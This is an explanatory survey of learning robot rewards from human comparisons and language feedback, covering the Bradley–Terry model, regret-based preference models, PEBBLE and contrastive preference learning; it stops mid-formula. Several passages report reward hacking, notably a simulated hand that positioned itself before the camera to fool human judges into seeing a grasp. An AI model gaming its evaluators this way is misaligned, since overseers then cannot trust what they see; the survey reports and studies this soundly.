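# Comparison-based and natural-language feedback for training robot behaviour

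## Teaching a robot without numerical rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a robot or simulated agent improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores what it did, and changes its behaviour to get higher numbers. Usually an engineer writes the rule that produces these numbers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people watch the robot and respond in simpler ways, such as choosing the better of two runs or saying that the arm should move more slowly. An algorithm then infers the robot's goal from their responses.

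In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) gave volunteers a kitchen task with a real robot arm. The arm had to take a spoon from a hook on the wall without passing over the pan on the stove below. People differ on how fast the arm should move.

A *state* is the robot's situation at one moment: the position of its joints, whether the gripper is closed, what the camera shows. An *action* is the command it carries out next. For Yang and colleagues a state was a camera image plus 22 readings from the arm's own sensors, and an action was seven numbers, six for moving the arm and one for the gripper. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one run, and a *segment* is a short piece of one. A *reward function* r gives each state s and action a a number. The *return* of a trajectory τ is the sum of these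 numbers over its T steps:

R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1})

Many algorithms also multiply later terms by a discount factor, so that earlier rewards count for more. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to pick its next action from its current state. In this framework, learning means finding the policy whose trajectories have the highest average return.

### Why the reward is hard to write

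Suppose an engineer gives the arm 10 points for taking the spoon, subtracts 1 for every second and subtracts another 5 for every second the gripper spends above the pan. One trajectory goes straight across and takes 4 seconds, including 1 second above the pan. Another goes around the pan and takes 7 seconds.

| Reward function | Return, straight across | Return, around the pan |
|---|---|---|
| As intended (−5 per second above the pan) | 10 − 4 − 5 = 1 | 10 − 7 = 3 |
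| Wrong weight (−2 per second above the pan) | 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 | 10 − 7 = 3 |
| Missing term (nothing about the pan) | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 7 = 3 |

If the reward has a wrong weight or a missing term, even a robot that learns perfectly will learn to swing the spoon over the pan. If a user prefers a slow arm, the designer could add 1 point per second instead of subtracting it. An arm that hovers beside the stove for 30 seconds and never touches the spoon would then earn 30 points, while one that takes the spoon in 12 seconds would earn 22. Researchers use the term reward hacking for behaviour that scores well on the written reward but misses its purpose.

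*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts such errors by type. In misweighting, the written reward includes the right concerns in the wrong proportion. With a wrong ontology, it measures a concern by the wrong quantity, such as the arm's height instead of its distance from the pan. Not every error does damage. In the paper's simulated traffic, setting the penalty on acceleration too low did not reduce the true objective, but setting the penalty on lane changes too low did.

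It is hard to tell in advance which weights matter, so engineers find them by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications whose authors described how they designed their rewards. All eight teams wrote a weighted sum, then adjusted its weights or terms by hand until the car drove acceptably. This may be less of a burden for some tasks. In simulations of human arm movement, *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) found that weights on distance could vary a thousandfold with hardly any effect if the reward had no effort term. When the reward included effort, weighting it too heavily made the task fail.

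In the spoon task, the right weight on speed also depends on who is in the kitchen, so tuning cannot find one weight that suits everyone. In principle, each user could set the weights. In a user study described in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), participants tuned the reward for Lunar Lander, a simple simulated spacecraft, and ended with widely different weights for distance, tilt, crashing and landing safely. Different weights can produce similar landings, so the participants may still have wanted the same things, but the spread suggests that the weights a person chooses are a poor guide to what they want.

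### Why scores drift

A user who cannot write a reward function might still grade each run from 1 to 10, but people do not use the scale consistently. Someone who gives an 8 to the first run in which the robot reaches the spoon has only 9 and 10 left for every better run.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people's scores for an action can depend on how the learner behaved earlier. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain cells, and to respond to every step with a slider that ran from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). The researchers scripted the dog to behave badly, passably or well for two rounds, depending on the participant's group, and then to take the same passable route for every group in the third. The first step of that route received an average score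 of +9.8 from people who had watched a bad dog, −18.3 from those who had watched a passable one and −10.8 from those who had watched a good one. Only the first group differed reliably from the other two. Praising improvement is a sensible way to teach, but an algorithm that treats each score as the fixed value of an action will learn the wrong thing from such scores.

Comparisons avoid part of this problem, since people judge each option against the other. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments with 100 people each. They randomly assigned each person either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger value, then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted errors. For distances between cities, 17% of the direct comparisons were wrong, against 46% of those converted from numbers. The median time was 84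 seconds for comparing and 305 for giving numbers, though people comparing gave only one answer per pair. None of the tasks involved robots, and the gap was small on a question of taste. When people judged the quality of advertising taglines, 29% of the direct comparisons conflicted with one another, against 31% of the converted ones.

AI judges show a similar pattern. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) notes that when one model both scores items and chooses between them, its scores and choices often disagree, and that pairwise choices match human judgement better, including on robot videos. Some researchers keep ratings but let raters decide how many grades to use. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants could rate robot clips using as few as two grades or as many as they found natural. This is easier for the rater, but a 1 on one person's scale of 0 to 1 has no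 obvious equivalent on another person's scale of 0 to 9.

### What a person can give instead

Ratings and comparisons are two of many options. Here are nine kinds of feedback, each applied to the spoon.

| Kind | What the person sees | What the person gives |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | One trajectory | A grade: "7 out of 10" |
| Comparison | Two trajectories | A choice: "the second" |
| Ranking | Three or more trajectories | An order from best to worst |
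| Demonstration | The kitchen, with no robot run to judge | A whole trajectory, for instance by steering the arm with a joystick |
| Correction | A run in progress or just finished | A change to it: a push away from the pan, a spoken "stop, go left", or a better action |
| Instruction | The kitchen, perhaps with a run | What to do: "reach for the spoon from the left" |
| Description | Possibly no run at all | What matters: "nothing should pass over a hot pan" |
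| Comparative phrase | One trajectory | How a better one would differ: "move farther from the pan" |
| Comparison with a reason | Two trajectories | A choice and its ground: "the second, because it stays clear of the pan" |

Published classifications divide this list in several ways. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) presents software that collects five broad types of feedback: evaluative, comparative, corrective, demonstrative and descriptive. The most useful division here is by intent, one of nine dimensions in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024). A person may evaluate what the robot did, instruct it in what to do, or describe what matters.

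People can use ratings, comparisons and rankings to evaluate how a task went without knowing how to do it themselves. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a ranking conveys more than a comparison but takes more mental effort. Comparisons can also be softer, with an "about equal" button or a slider for how much better one option is.

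Demonstrations are informative because they give the robot an example action for every step, but they are hard to provide. According to Bıyık's *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), people's demonstrations often fall short because remote control is difficult, robots have many joints to manage, and human attention is limited. People also do not always demonstrate the behaviour they want. For example, someone who is nervous with a joystick may steer a robot arm slowly but want it to move fast.

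A correction takes less work from the person, who only changes part of a run that the robot supplies. Kaufmann and colleagues use the word only for changes made after the run and call changes made during it "interventions", but in ordinary use "correction" covers both. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how a push shows the exact movement but not the intention behind it, while speech can state the intention without specifying the movement. For example, a user who shoves the arm to the left may be protecting the pan, avoiding the heat or making room for their own elbow.

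In verbal feedback, an instruction names an action, while a description states a fact or rule that may apply to many actions. A comparative phrase such as "move farther from the pan" refers to the trajectory the person has just watched, and gives a direction of change but not an amount. The same phrase can also serve as a correction. It affects only the current run if the arm moves away from the pan immediately and the robot retains nothing, but it can affect every later run if an algorithm treats it as evidence about the reward function.

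When a person chooses between two options, the reason for the choice can be unclear, so it helps to ask for the reason too. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants a robot arm to fetch a box large enough to hold toys. Every question shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the user always picks the large red box. A reward function based on redness would fit these answers perfectly but fail when the large box is blue. The explanation "because it is large" would show that size is what matters. The robot can also explain its questions to the person. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) accompany each comparison with a note on the features the robot is unsure about, so that the person knows what to look at.

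People can therefore use language to give several kinds of feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues classify natural language as description in their survey, while Metz and colleagues count spoken corrections as instruction, and "that was terrible" is effectively a rating. Anyone who claims that robots learn faster from language needs to specify what kind of sentence they mean.

### How the field arose

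Researchers were training agents on human praise and blame before 2010, mostly by treating the signals as numbers. In 2011 two groups, Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning, which infers the objective from qualitative judgements such as "this run is better than that one". In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used choices between short clips to train a neural network as the reward function, an approach developers later adopted for language models. The same year, Sadigh and colleagues used active learning, in which the robot selects the comparisons it asks about. Language feedback for robots grew quickly in the 2020s, at first as a way to correct plans and movements. Yang and colleagues presented their 2024 method as the first to learn a reward function from comparative phrases. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory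 Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended that method so that the robot also selects which trajectory to show. By 2026 Hwang and colleagues were attaching reasons to comparisons.

### The argument for language

The researchers who proposed comparative phrases did so because they found comparisons wasteful. A user watches two trajectories, answers with one choice and, as Hirota and colleagues complain, has no way to say why. The case for phrases rests on four premises:

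1. **A phrase carries more information than a choice.** The answer to a comparison holds at most one bit, which is the content of a single yes or no. "Move farther from the pan" names a quality and the direction in which it should change. It is also informative that the person mentioned the pan when they could have mentioned speed.
2. **The robot can extract this information.** A model that has already learned how phrases correspond to differences between trajectories can convert a new phrase into evidence about the reward function.
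3. **People can give phrases accurately and at no greater cost.** They watch one trajectory where a comparison requires two, and they speak or type much as they would to another person.
4. **Fewer or quicker answers yield good behaviour sooner.** If each answer teaches more, or takes less time, the robot reaches a policy that suits its user earlier.

Bıyık reports in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that robots learn almost twice as fast from language feedback as from comparisons, measured in wall-clock time.

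## What a choice between two behaviours says about what a person wants

Whether a robot learns faster from language than from comparisons depends partly on how much its algorithm can learn from each comparison. To learn about the reward function from a person's choice, the algorithm needs a model of how people choose.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most methods use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of choosing trajectory A over trajectory B depend on the difference between their returns:

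P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

Suppose the arm can reach the spoon by two detours around the pan, and the reward is 10 points for the spoon minus 1 per second. A 7-second detour has a return of 3, and an 8-second one has a return of 2. If β is 1, the model predicts that the user will pick the quicker detour 73% of the time. If β is 5, it predicts 99%. Returns of 103 and 102 would give the same percentages, since only the difference counts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how likely each is to win.

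The number β is the *rationality coefficient*. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as it grows, they pick the behaviour with the higher return more reliably. The name is slightly misleading, because a blurry video can lower β as easily as poor judgement can. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the formula by assuming that people's choices are as random as possible for a given average shortfall from the best option, and a larger shortfall gives a smaller β.

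People are also more reliable at some kinds of feedback than at others. If a robot treats clumsy joystick demonstrations as nearly perfect, it will infer the wrong reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) therefore recommends estimating β separately for each kind of feedback, and suggests a higher value for comparisons because these may be much easier to give than demonstrations.

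### Fitting a reward function to the answers

A reward function has adjustable parameters, such as the weights on speed and distance or the connections in a neural network. For any setting of these parameters, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability to each answer the person gave. Training searches for the setting that makes all the answers together most probable. Multiplying hundreds of probabilities produces a tiny number, so programmers add up their logarithms instead and reverse the sign:

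loss = −Σ ln P(chosen preferred to rejected) = Σ ln(1 + exp(−β(R(chosen) − R(rejected))))

This is the *cross-entropy loss*, and lower is better. In the example with β = 1, the loss is 0.31 if the user picks the quicker detour and 1.31 if they pick the slower one. Training raises the return of the chosen trajectory and lowers that of the rejected one, in proportion to the probability that the formula gave to the opposite answer. That probability is 0.27 if the user picks the quicker detour and 0.73 if they pick the slower one. Answers that the reward function already predicts therefore change it very little.

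If two returns differ by 10, a misclick adds about 10 to this loss, as much as 32 expected answers do in the detour example. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, however easy the question. Every answer then has a probability of at least 5%, which caps its loss at about 3. But this also greatly reduces the influence of an honest answer that contradicts the current reward function.

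### What choices leave undetermined

Some facts about the reward can't be learned from a person's choices, however many questions the person answers. The predicted choices depend only on differences between returns, so adding 100 to every return changes none of them. Christiano and colleagues deal with this by shifting and rescaling the learned rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread.

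The scale of the reward is also undetermined, because the formula contains only the product of β and the difference in returns. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged. Many researchers set β to 1 and learn the size of the rewards during training. This is harmless when a robot has one user, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. It matters when a robot must balance two users, because a user who answers very consistently and a user who cares very strongly can produce the same data.

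A constant reward *per step* is more troublesome. Adding c to the reward at every step raises the return of a k-step segment by c × k. This cancels when two segments of equal length are compared, but otherwise it changes the difference in their returns by c times the difference in length.

| | Straight across (4 seconds) | Around the pan (7 seconds) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended return | 1 | 3 | 2 |
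| With 2 extra points per second, whole runs | 1 + 8 = 9 | 3 + 14 = 17 | 8 |
| Change if the user sees 3 seconds of each | +6 | +6 | 0 |

Most comparison methods show clips of equal length, so they cannot detect the constant, even though it can reverse the task. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give the example of a robot that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If the learned reward is +1 per step instead, the robot does best by avoiding the goal forever, just as the arm earned points by hovering beside the stove.

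A common fix for this is to make every run the same length, so the robot gains no extra reward by delaying. The robot must then keep acting after it has finished the task, and the reward must also be defined for that idle time. Knox and colleagues found that, in grid worlds where runs could end early, learning from summed rewards failed badly without such a fix.

People's mistakes can show how much more they value one outcome than another. Knox and colleagues describe a gamble that wins some amount or loses 10 points with equal chance, while a safe option gives 0. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who never makes mistakes will choose the win over the safe option and the safe option over the loss in both cases, so their choices between outcomes don't show whether the gamble is worth taking. Someone who makes mistakes will choose the better outcome more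 often when the gap in value is larger. With β = 0.1, they choose the safe option over the loss 73% of the time, and the win over the safe option 75% of the time if the win is 11 but 71% if it is 9. Telling these percentages apart would take thousands of answers.

The environment also limits what choices can reveal. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave several rewards possible. For example, if the pan always sits on the hot burner, no comparison in that kitchen can show whether the user is protecting the pan or avoiding the heat. Their method selects several environments that reveal different parts of the reward. With the same amount of feedback, it led to better behaviour in new environments than spreading the feedback evenly, but someone has to supply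 the extra environments.

### Other feedback as choices

Jeon and colleagues generalise the Bradley–Terry model to feedback that does not look like a choice. In their framework, *reward-rational choice*, the algorithm needs to know which options the person had and which trajectories each option stands for. They call the link between an option and its trajectories its *grounding*. The probability of choosing option c is then

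P(c) = exp(β × return of c) / (sum of exp(β × return) over all the options)

If an option stands for several trajectories, its return is their average return. When there are two options and each stands for one trajectory, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of choosing each option.

| Feedback | Options | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on the screen | The trajectories themselves |
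| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have steered | The trajectories themselves |
| Push | Every push the person could have given | The robot's run, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Emergency stop | Press the button or leave it alone | The run up to that moment followed by standing still, or the full run |
| Praise or blame | "Good" or "bad" | The robot's run, or the run the person expected |
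| Sentence | Everything the person might have said | All trajectories that fit the sentence |

Under this framework, an emergency stop can reveal a lot about what a user wants. Suppose the arm is on its 4-second route straight across the stove, and the user presses the button after 2 seconds, just before the gripper reaches the pan. Standing still for the remaining 2 seconds gives a return of −4. Carrying on would have given 10 − 4 = 6, minus the penalty this user would assign to a second above the pan. If the user is perfectly rational, that penalty must be at least 10 points, which is as much as the spoon is worth.

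This inference depends on having the right list of options. If the user thought that the button would make the arm choose another route, the cost could be far lower. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm that has to guess the options may guess wrong and infer a worse reward. A comparison avoids this problem because both options are on the screen.

The framework also lets researchers compare different kinds of feedback. Larian and colleagues allowed five queries for each kind in a small simulated task and checked which reward functions remained possible. Demonstrations ruled out the most, because one demonstration is treated as preferred to many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, because they can rank any two trajectories, including bad ones that nobody would demonstrate.

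### Does a spoken phrase fit?

Jeon and colleagues do include language, treating a sentence as a choice among those the person might have used and grounding each one in the trajectories that fit it. This captures more than the sentence's literal meaning. An arm that never moves obeys "keep off the pan", but a user who wanted it to stay still would probably have said "don't move".

Suppose there are only these two sentences and two trajectories, going around the pan and staying still. One user wants the spoon and gives 3 points to going around and 0 to staying still, while another wants stillness and gives the reverse. "Keep off the pan" fits both trajectories, so its average return is 1.5 for either user. "Don't move" fits only staying still, so its return is 0 for the first user and 3 for the second. With β = 1, the first user says "keep off the pan" 82% of the time and the second says it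 18% of the time. Hearing it should multiply the robot's odds that the user wants the spoon by about 4.5.

The meaning of a comparative phrase such as "move farther from the pan" depends on the run the user has just watched. A sensible grounding includes only trajectories that pass farther from the pan than that run did but are otherwise roughly the same. Without the second condition, it would also include trajectories in which the arm retreats to the far end of the kitchen.

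Phrases fit the framework, but they need more assumptions than comparisons do. A user who says "move farther from the pan" may have considered the arm's speed and found it acceptable, or may not have noticed it. Their silence about speed is informative only in the first case. The argument that phrases carry more information than choices relies partly on such silences, but the algorithm cannot observe which sentences a person considered.

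### Equal returns, different prospects

The Bradley–Terry formula can use any score for the two options. Most robotics methods use the summed reward of each clip, which ignores where the clip starts and ends. Imagine that the arm is 5 seconds from the spoon and loses 1 point per second. In one 2-second clip it moves towards the spoon, and in another it moves away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the model predicts that people will choose each one half the time, although almost anyone would choose the first.

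Knox and colleagues propose scoring each clip by its *regret*, the amount of return that the robot's actions have thrown away compared with acting optimally. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

regret = V(start) − (summed reward + V(end))

where V is the best return still achievable from a state. At the start, the arm can still get 10 − 5 = 5 points. After moving towards the spoon, it can get 7 more, and the regret is 5 − (−2 + 7) = 0. After moving away, it can get only 3 more, and the regret is 5 − (−2 + 3) = 4. Putting regret into the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, and favouring the lower value, gives a 98% chance that the person chooses the first clip.

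The two models can also rank a pair of clips in opposite orders. Knox and colleagues describe a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall, which ends just before the crash, and a clip of a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward, so the summed-reward model ranks the clip of the car about to crash higher.

To test whether regret or summed reward better predicts people's choices, Knox and colleagues taught online participants a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Participants learned what each road surface, coin and obstacle was worth in dollars, played some rounds, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained. Regret predicted held-out answers better than summed reward did, but neither model predicted individual answers well. The average loss was 0.57 for regret,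 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, which means the typical probability assigned to a person's actual answer was about 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively.

The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model, but with 180 or more, both always did. If anything, the comparison favoured summed reward, because the researchers had collected a second batch of answers specifically to help it. Without that batch, the summed-reward model produced policies worse than acting at random.

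Regret takes more computation. To calculate V, the algorithm must know the best policy for a reward function that it is still learning, and V changes whenever the reward does. Knox and colleagues approximated V with a set of policies prepared in advance. This worked for a reward with six features, but it was slower and made training less stable. Their model also assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which novices may not be able to do.

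There are several ways to avoid this computation:

- **Show complete runs.** If both runs start in the same state and continue to the end, and actions have predictable results, the two models make identical predictions. The user has to watch longer videos.
- **Learn the policy directly.** *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points to contrastive preference learning, which uses the regret model but skips the reward function, so it does not have to recalculate V. The designer is left without a separate reward to inspect.
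- **Change how people answer.** The same 2025 paper studies ways of getting people to answer as a chosen model assumes. This takes preparation, and the answers then depend partly on the researchers' instructions.

Many researchers still use summed rewards because they are simpler and most existing methods rely on them. If people actually answer by regret, such a method learns *optimal advantages* rather than rewards, according to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). An optimal advantage measures how far an action falls short of the best one available.

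A robot that must grip, lift, carry and place a cup fails if any stage fails, so its goal is not a sum of scores for each stage. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies learning from a fixed set of recorded runs. If the goal is a sum and people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, a robot can learn from comparisons at nearly the same rate as from a numerical score for each run. If every stage must succeed and the only label is overall success or failure, the number of runs needed can double with each added stage. Learning stays manageable for some other ways of combining the stages, but the designer has to know the rule in advance.

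### Near-ties

If two runs have returns of 3.0 and 2.9, the model predicts at β = 1 that the user will choose the first run 52% of the time. The answer is nearly random, so it teaches the robot almost nothing, but it takes as much of the user's time as any other answer.

Christiano and colleagues let people say that two clips are equally good. The algorithm counts this as half a vote for each clip, which makes the loss lowest when their returns are equal, so a tie provides information. But the Bradley–Terry model has no probability for "equal", so it cannot predict when someone will choose that option. One user may choose it for any difference under a second, while another may choose it only for identical runs.

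People may also be unable to decide because one run is faster and the other safer. This differs from finding the runs equal, so Christiano and colleagues provide a separate button for it and discard those answers. This keeps false ties out of the training data, but it wastes the query and loses cases where the user's priorities conflict. Bıyık also asks people how strongly they prefer one option, which can distinguish a slight preference from a clear one. The algorithm then needs a model of how each person uses the scale, as it does with ratings.

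### Preferences that run in a circle

Returns are numbers, so if A has a higher return than B and B a higher return than C, then A must have a higher return than C. People's preferences do not always work this way. Suppose a user prefers whichever run is better on two of three qualities:

| Run | Distance from the pan | Speed | Steadiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Worst | Best | Middle |
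| C | Middle | Worst | Best |

Suppose a user compares behaviours A, B and C in pairs and prefers whichever is better on at least two of speed, steadiness and distance. B beats A on speed and steadiness, C beats B on distance and steadiness, and A beats C on distance and speed. If the user compares each pair once, the Bradley–Terry model fits best when all three returns are equal. It then predicts an even split on every pair, although the user has a clear preference each time. The same can happen when a robot pools several people's answers, even if each person is consistent.

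A circle in the data does not prove that someone has circular preferences. If three runs are equally good and a person chooses at random between each pair, the three answers will form a circle a quarter of the time, on average. Researchers would have to repeat the questions to tell random choices from circular preferences.

*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that a reward function exists. It uses a *preference margin*, a number that measures how strongly the user prefers one option to another and changes sign when the two are swapped. Ordinary rewards are the special case where the margin between A and C always equals the margin between A and B plus the margin between B and C.

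With circular preferences there may be no best behaviour, so their method looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. This often means mixing behaviours. In one of their tests, with a simulated walker, tall postures beat fast ones, fast beat stable, and stable beat tall. The best policy spends a third of its time on each. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that such a policy always exists under certain conditions, and that it need not depend on the past.

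They compared their algorithm, Hedged Policy Iteration, with an earlier method on 13 simulated tasks. They measured efficiency by the area under the learning curve, which summarises performance throughout training. The new algorithm was clearly more efficient on both tasks with circular preferences and on six of the 11 standard tasks. It was clearly less efficient on one standard task. Programs supplied all the preferences, so the experiments do not show how often people's preferences are circular or whether users would like the result. For example, someone who chose A over C may not want an arm that switches unpredictably among three routes.

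The proofs also require that, under any fixed policy, the robot eventually settles into a single set of recurring situations. Occasionally resetting the task can ensure this. When the margins must be estimated from human choices, Colaço Carr and colleagues suggest fitting them with the same S-shaped curve that Bradley and Terry used, so the method still relies on an assumption about how people make mistakes, even though it doesn't use a reward function.

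Using the choice probabilities themselves as margins would be simpler but can favour the wrong policy. Suppose a new policy scores 2 points higher than the old one in 80% of runs and 10 points lower in the rest. At β = 1, people would prefer the new policy in about 70% of comparisons, although its average return is 0.4 points lower.

### When the camera misleads

The Bradley–Terry model allows for random mistakes, which average out over many answers, but not for a mistake that everyone makes. In 2017, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand instead moved between the camera and the object, which fooled the people judging the videos into thinking it was grasping the object.

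The judges consistently chose what looked like a successful grasp, so lowering β to account for random answers would not have helped. More comparisons from the same viewpoint would have strengthened the mistake.

OpenAI fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier to judge where the hand was. The fix was simple, but someone first had to notice the trick, and the lines would not help people notice a different one. A second camera would help people notice more such tricks but give them more video to watch. Using phrases instead of choices would not solve the problem either, since a user who believes the hand is holding the object has no reason to say "move closer".

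## From comparisons to trained behaviour

A reward function fitted to people's choices can rank trajectories, but the robot still needs a policy. Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that collecting all the comparisons first, fitting the reward function once and then training the policy on it worked poorly. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that none of the early clips contained, where the learned reward is unreliable. In the video game Pong, this method sometimes produced agents that avoided losing points but did not score any, so the same rally continued indefinitely.

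### The 2017 loop

Christiano and colleagues therefore kept asking for comparisons during training. Their method has three parts, which run at the same time so that the agent does not have to wait for a person:

1. The policy acts in a simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the predicted reward.
2. The program cuts clips of 1 to 2 seconds from the agent's runs and shows them to a person in pairs.
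3. The program refits the reward function to all the answers so far, and the policy trains on the new version.

The first clips show an untrained agent moving at random. Questions become less frequent as training continues, arriving about half as often once training has run for twice as long. This schedule gives the agent a usable reward early and leaves some questions for the situations it meets later.

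The reward function is an *ensemble* of three neural networks. Each network learns from a different random sample of the answers, and the program averages their rescaled outputs. The program then selects for comparison the pairs on which the networks' predictions differ most, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

| Task | Human answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
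| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Clear learning on most games, but the agent never passed the first level of Q*bert |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated flips with upright landings |
| A two-legged runner moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned, with under an hour of answering |

Most of the people answering the robot and Atari questions were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. They took 3 to 5 seconds per question and judged less than 1% of the agent's experience. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run, so the small differences between tasks mean little.

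On the robot tasks in this early experiment, a person's answer was usually between half as useful and just as useful as an answer from a program that knew the true reward. For a four-legged robot called Ant, people's answers were more useful than the program's. The researchers had asked people, in a sentence of plain language, to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, and this apparently made the learned reward easier to follow.

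The agent learned more per answer from longer clips, but less per frame of video. With single frames instead of clips, the method would have needed many more answers to perform as well.

### How PEBBLE saved answers

The 2017 loop used *on-policy* algorithms, which learn from runs of the current policy and then discard them. This suits a reward function that keeps changing, because the latest version scores every run. But on-policy algorithms need a lot of practice. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) gave one 3.84 million extra steps in simulation. A physical arm that takes 10 actions a second would need 107 hours to collect as many, and someone would have to put the spoon back on its hook between runs.

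*Off-policy* algorithms store every step and reuse it many times, but the stored rewards go out of date. Suppose the arm passes over the pan early in training, when the reward function gives that second +1. The user later rejects several such clips, and the reward function now gives that same second −5. If the algorithm keeps learning from the stored +1, the policy will learn to pass over the pan again.

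*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solved this by recalculating the reward of every stored step whenever the reward function changes, which requires no new robot movement or human answers.

They also had the agent explore without feedback for 10,000 steps before the first question, because a person has little basis for choosing between clips of random twitching. The agent's reward is then the logarithm of the distance from its current state to the k-th nearest state it has stored. This reward is high in unfamiliar situations, so the agent learns a range of movements that a person can sensibly compare.

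Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated walking and running tasks in which a program answered the questions. With 1,400 answers, it performed as well as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. Their updated version of the 2017 method did not match its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers. On a four-legged walker, relabelling the stored steps improved learning considerably, and exploring first improved it further.

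The PEBBLE researchers also answered questions themselves, and taught the one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 answers. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 in 2017. Neither team looked for the smallest number that would work, so the eighteenfold difference is only a rough guide. It still matters for any claim that language is faster than comparisons, because a language method could be much faster than the 2017 method but slower than PEBBLE.

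In another test, a two-legged walker trained on a hand-written reward earned top scores while walking on only one leg. It used both legs after 200 human answers.

### Training without a separate reward function

Fitting a reward function and then a policy allows errors to build up. If the reward function overrates an action, the algorithm's estimates of future reward are also wrong, and the policy then acts on them. Two methods from 2023 remove the separate reward function. Both can learn from a fixed set of recordings, so the robot does not have to practise during training.

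The first, by Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, uses a function that many reinforcement learning algorithms already train. Q(s, a) is the return the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Subtracting the value of the next state from Q leaves the reward for that one step:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (average value of the next state)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the arm is 5 seconds from a spoon worth 10 points and loses 1 point per second. Without discounting, moving towards the spoon has a Q of 5. The next state has a value of 6, so the implied reward is −1. The algorithm puts such implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts Q until they predict people's answers.

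Adding the same constant to every reward does not change how two equally long clips compare, so Q could grow without limit. Hejna and Sadigh prevent this with a penalty on large implied rewards. On one set of recordings of a hopping robot, removing the penalty cut the normalised score from 74 to 10.

The method matched or beat the researchers' own reward-function baseline on six of eight datasets with human answers, with 20% fewer parameters and less variation between training runs. On another hopping dataset, however, it scored 75 against the baseline's 103. Training was sometimes unstable because Q has to fit people's answers and track an improving policy at the same time.

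*Contrastive preference learning* (CPL), the method of Hejna and colleagues, goes further and trains only the policy. It assumes that people choose by regret, so the score of a clip is the sum of its optimal advantages. CPL also assumes that the agent earns a small bonus for keeping its actions varied. The best policy then takes each action with probability

π(a | s) = exp(A(s, a) / α)

where A is the optimal advantage and α sets the size of the bonus. Taking logarithms gives A = α ln π, so the policy's own probabilities can replace the advantages in the Bradley–Terry formula:

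P(first clip preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(Σ ln π(first clip) − Σ ln π(second clip))))

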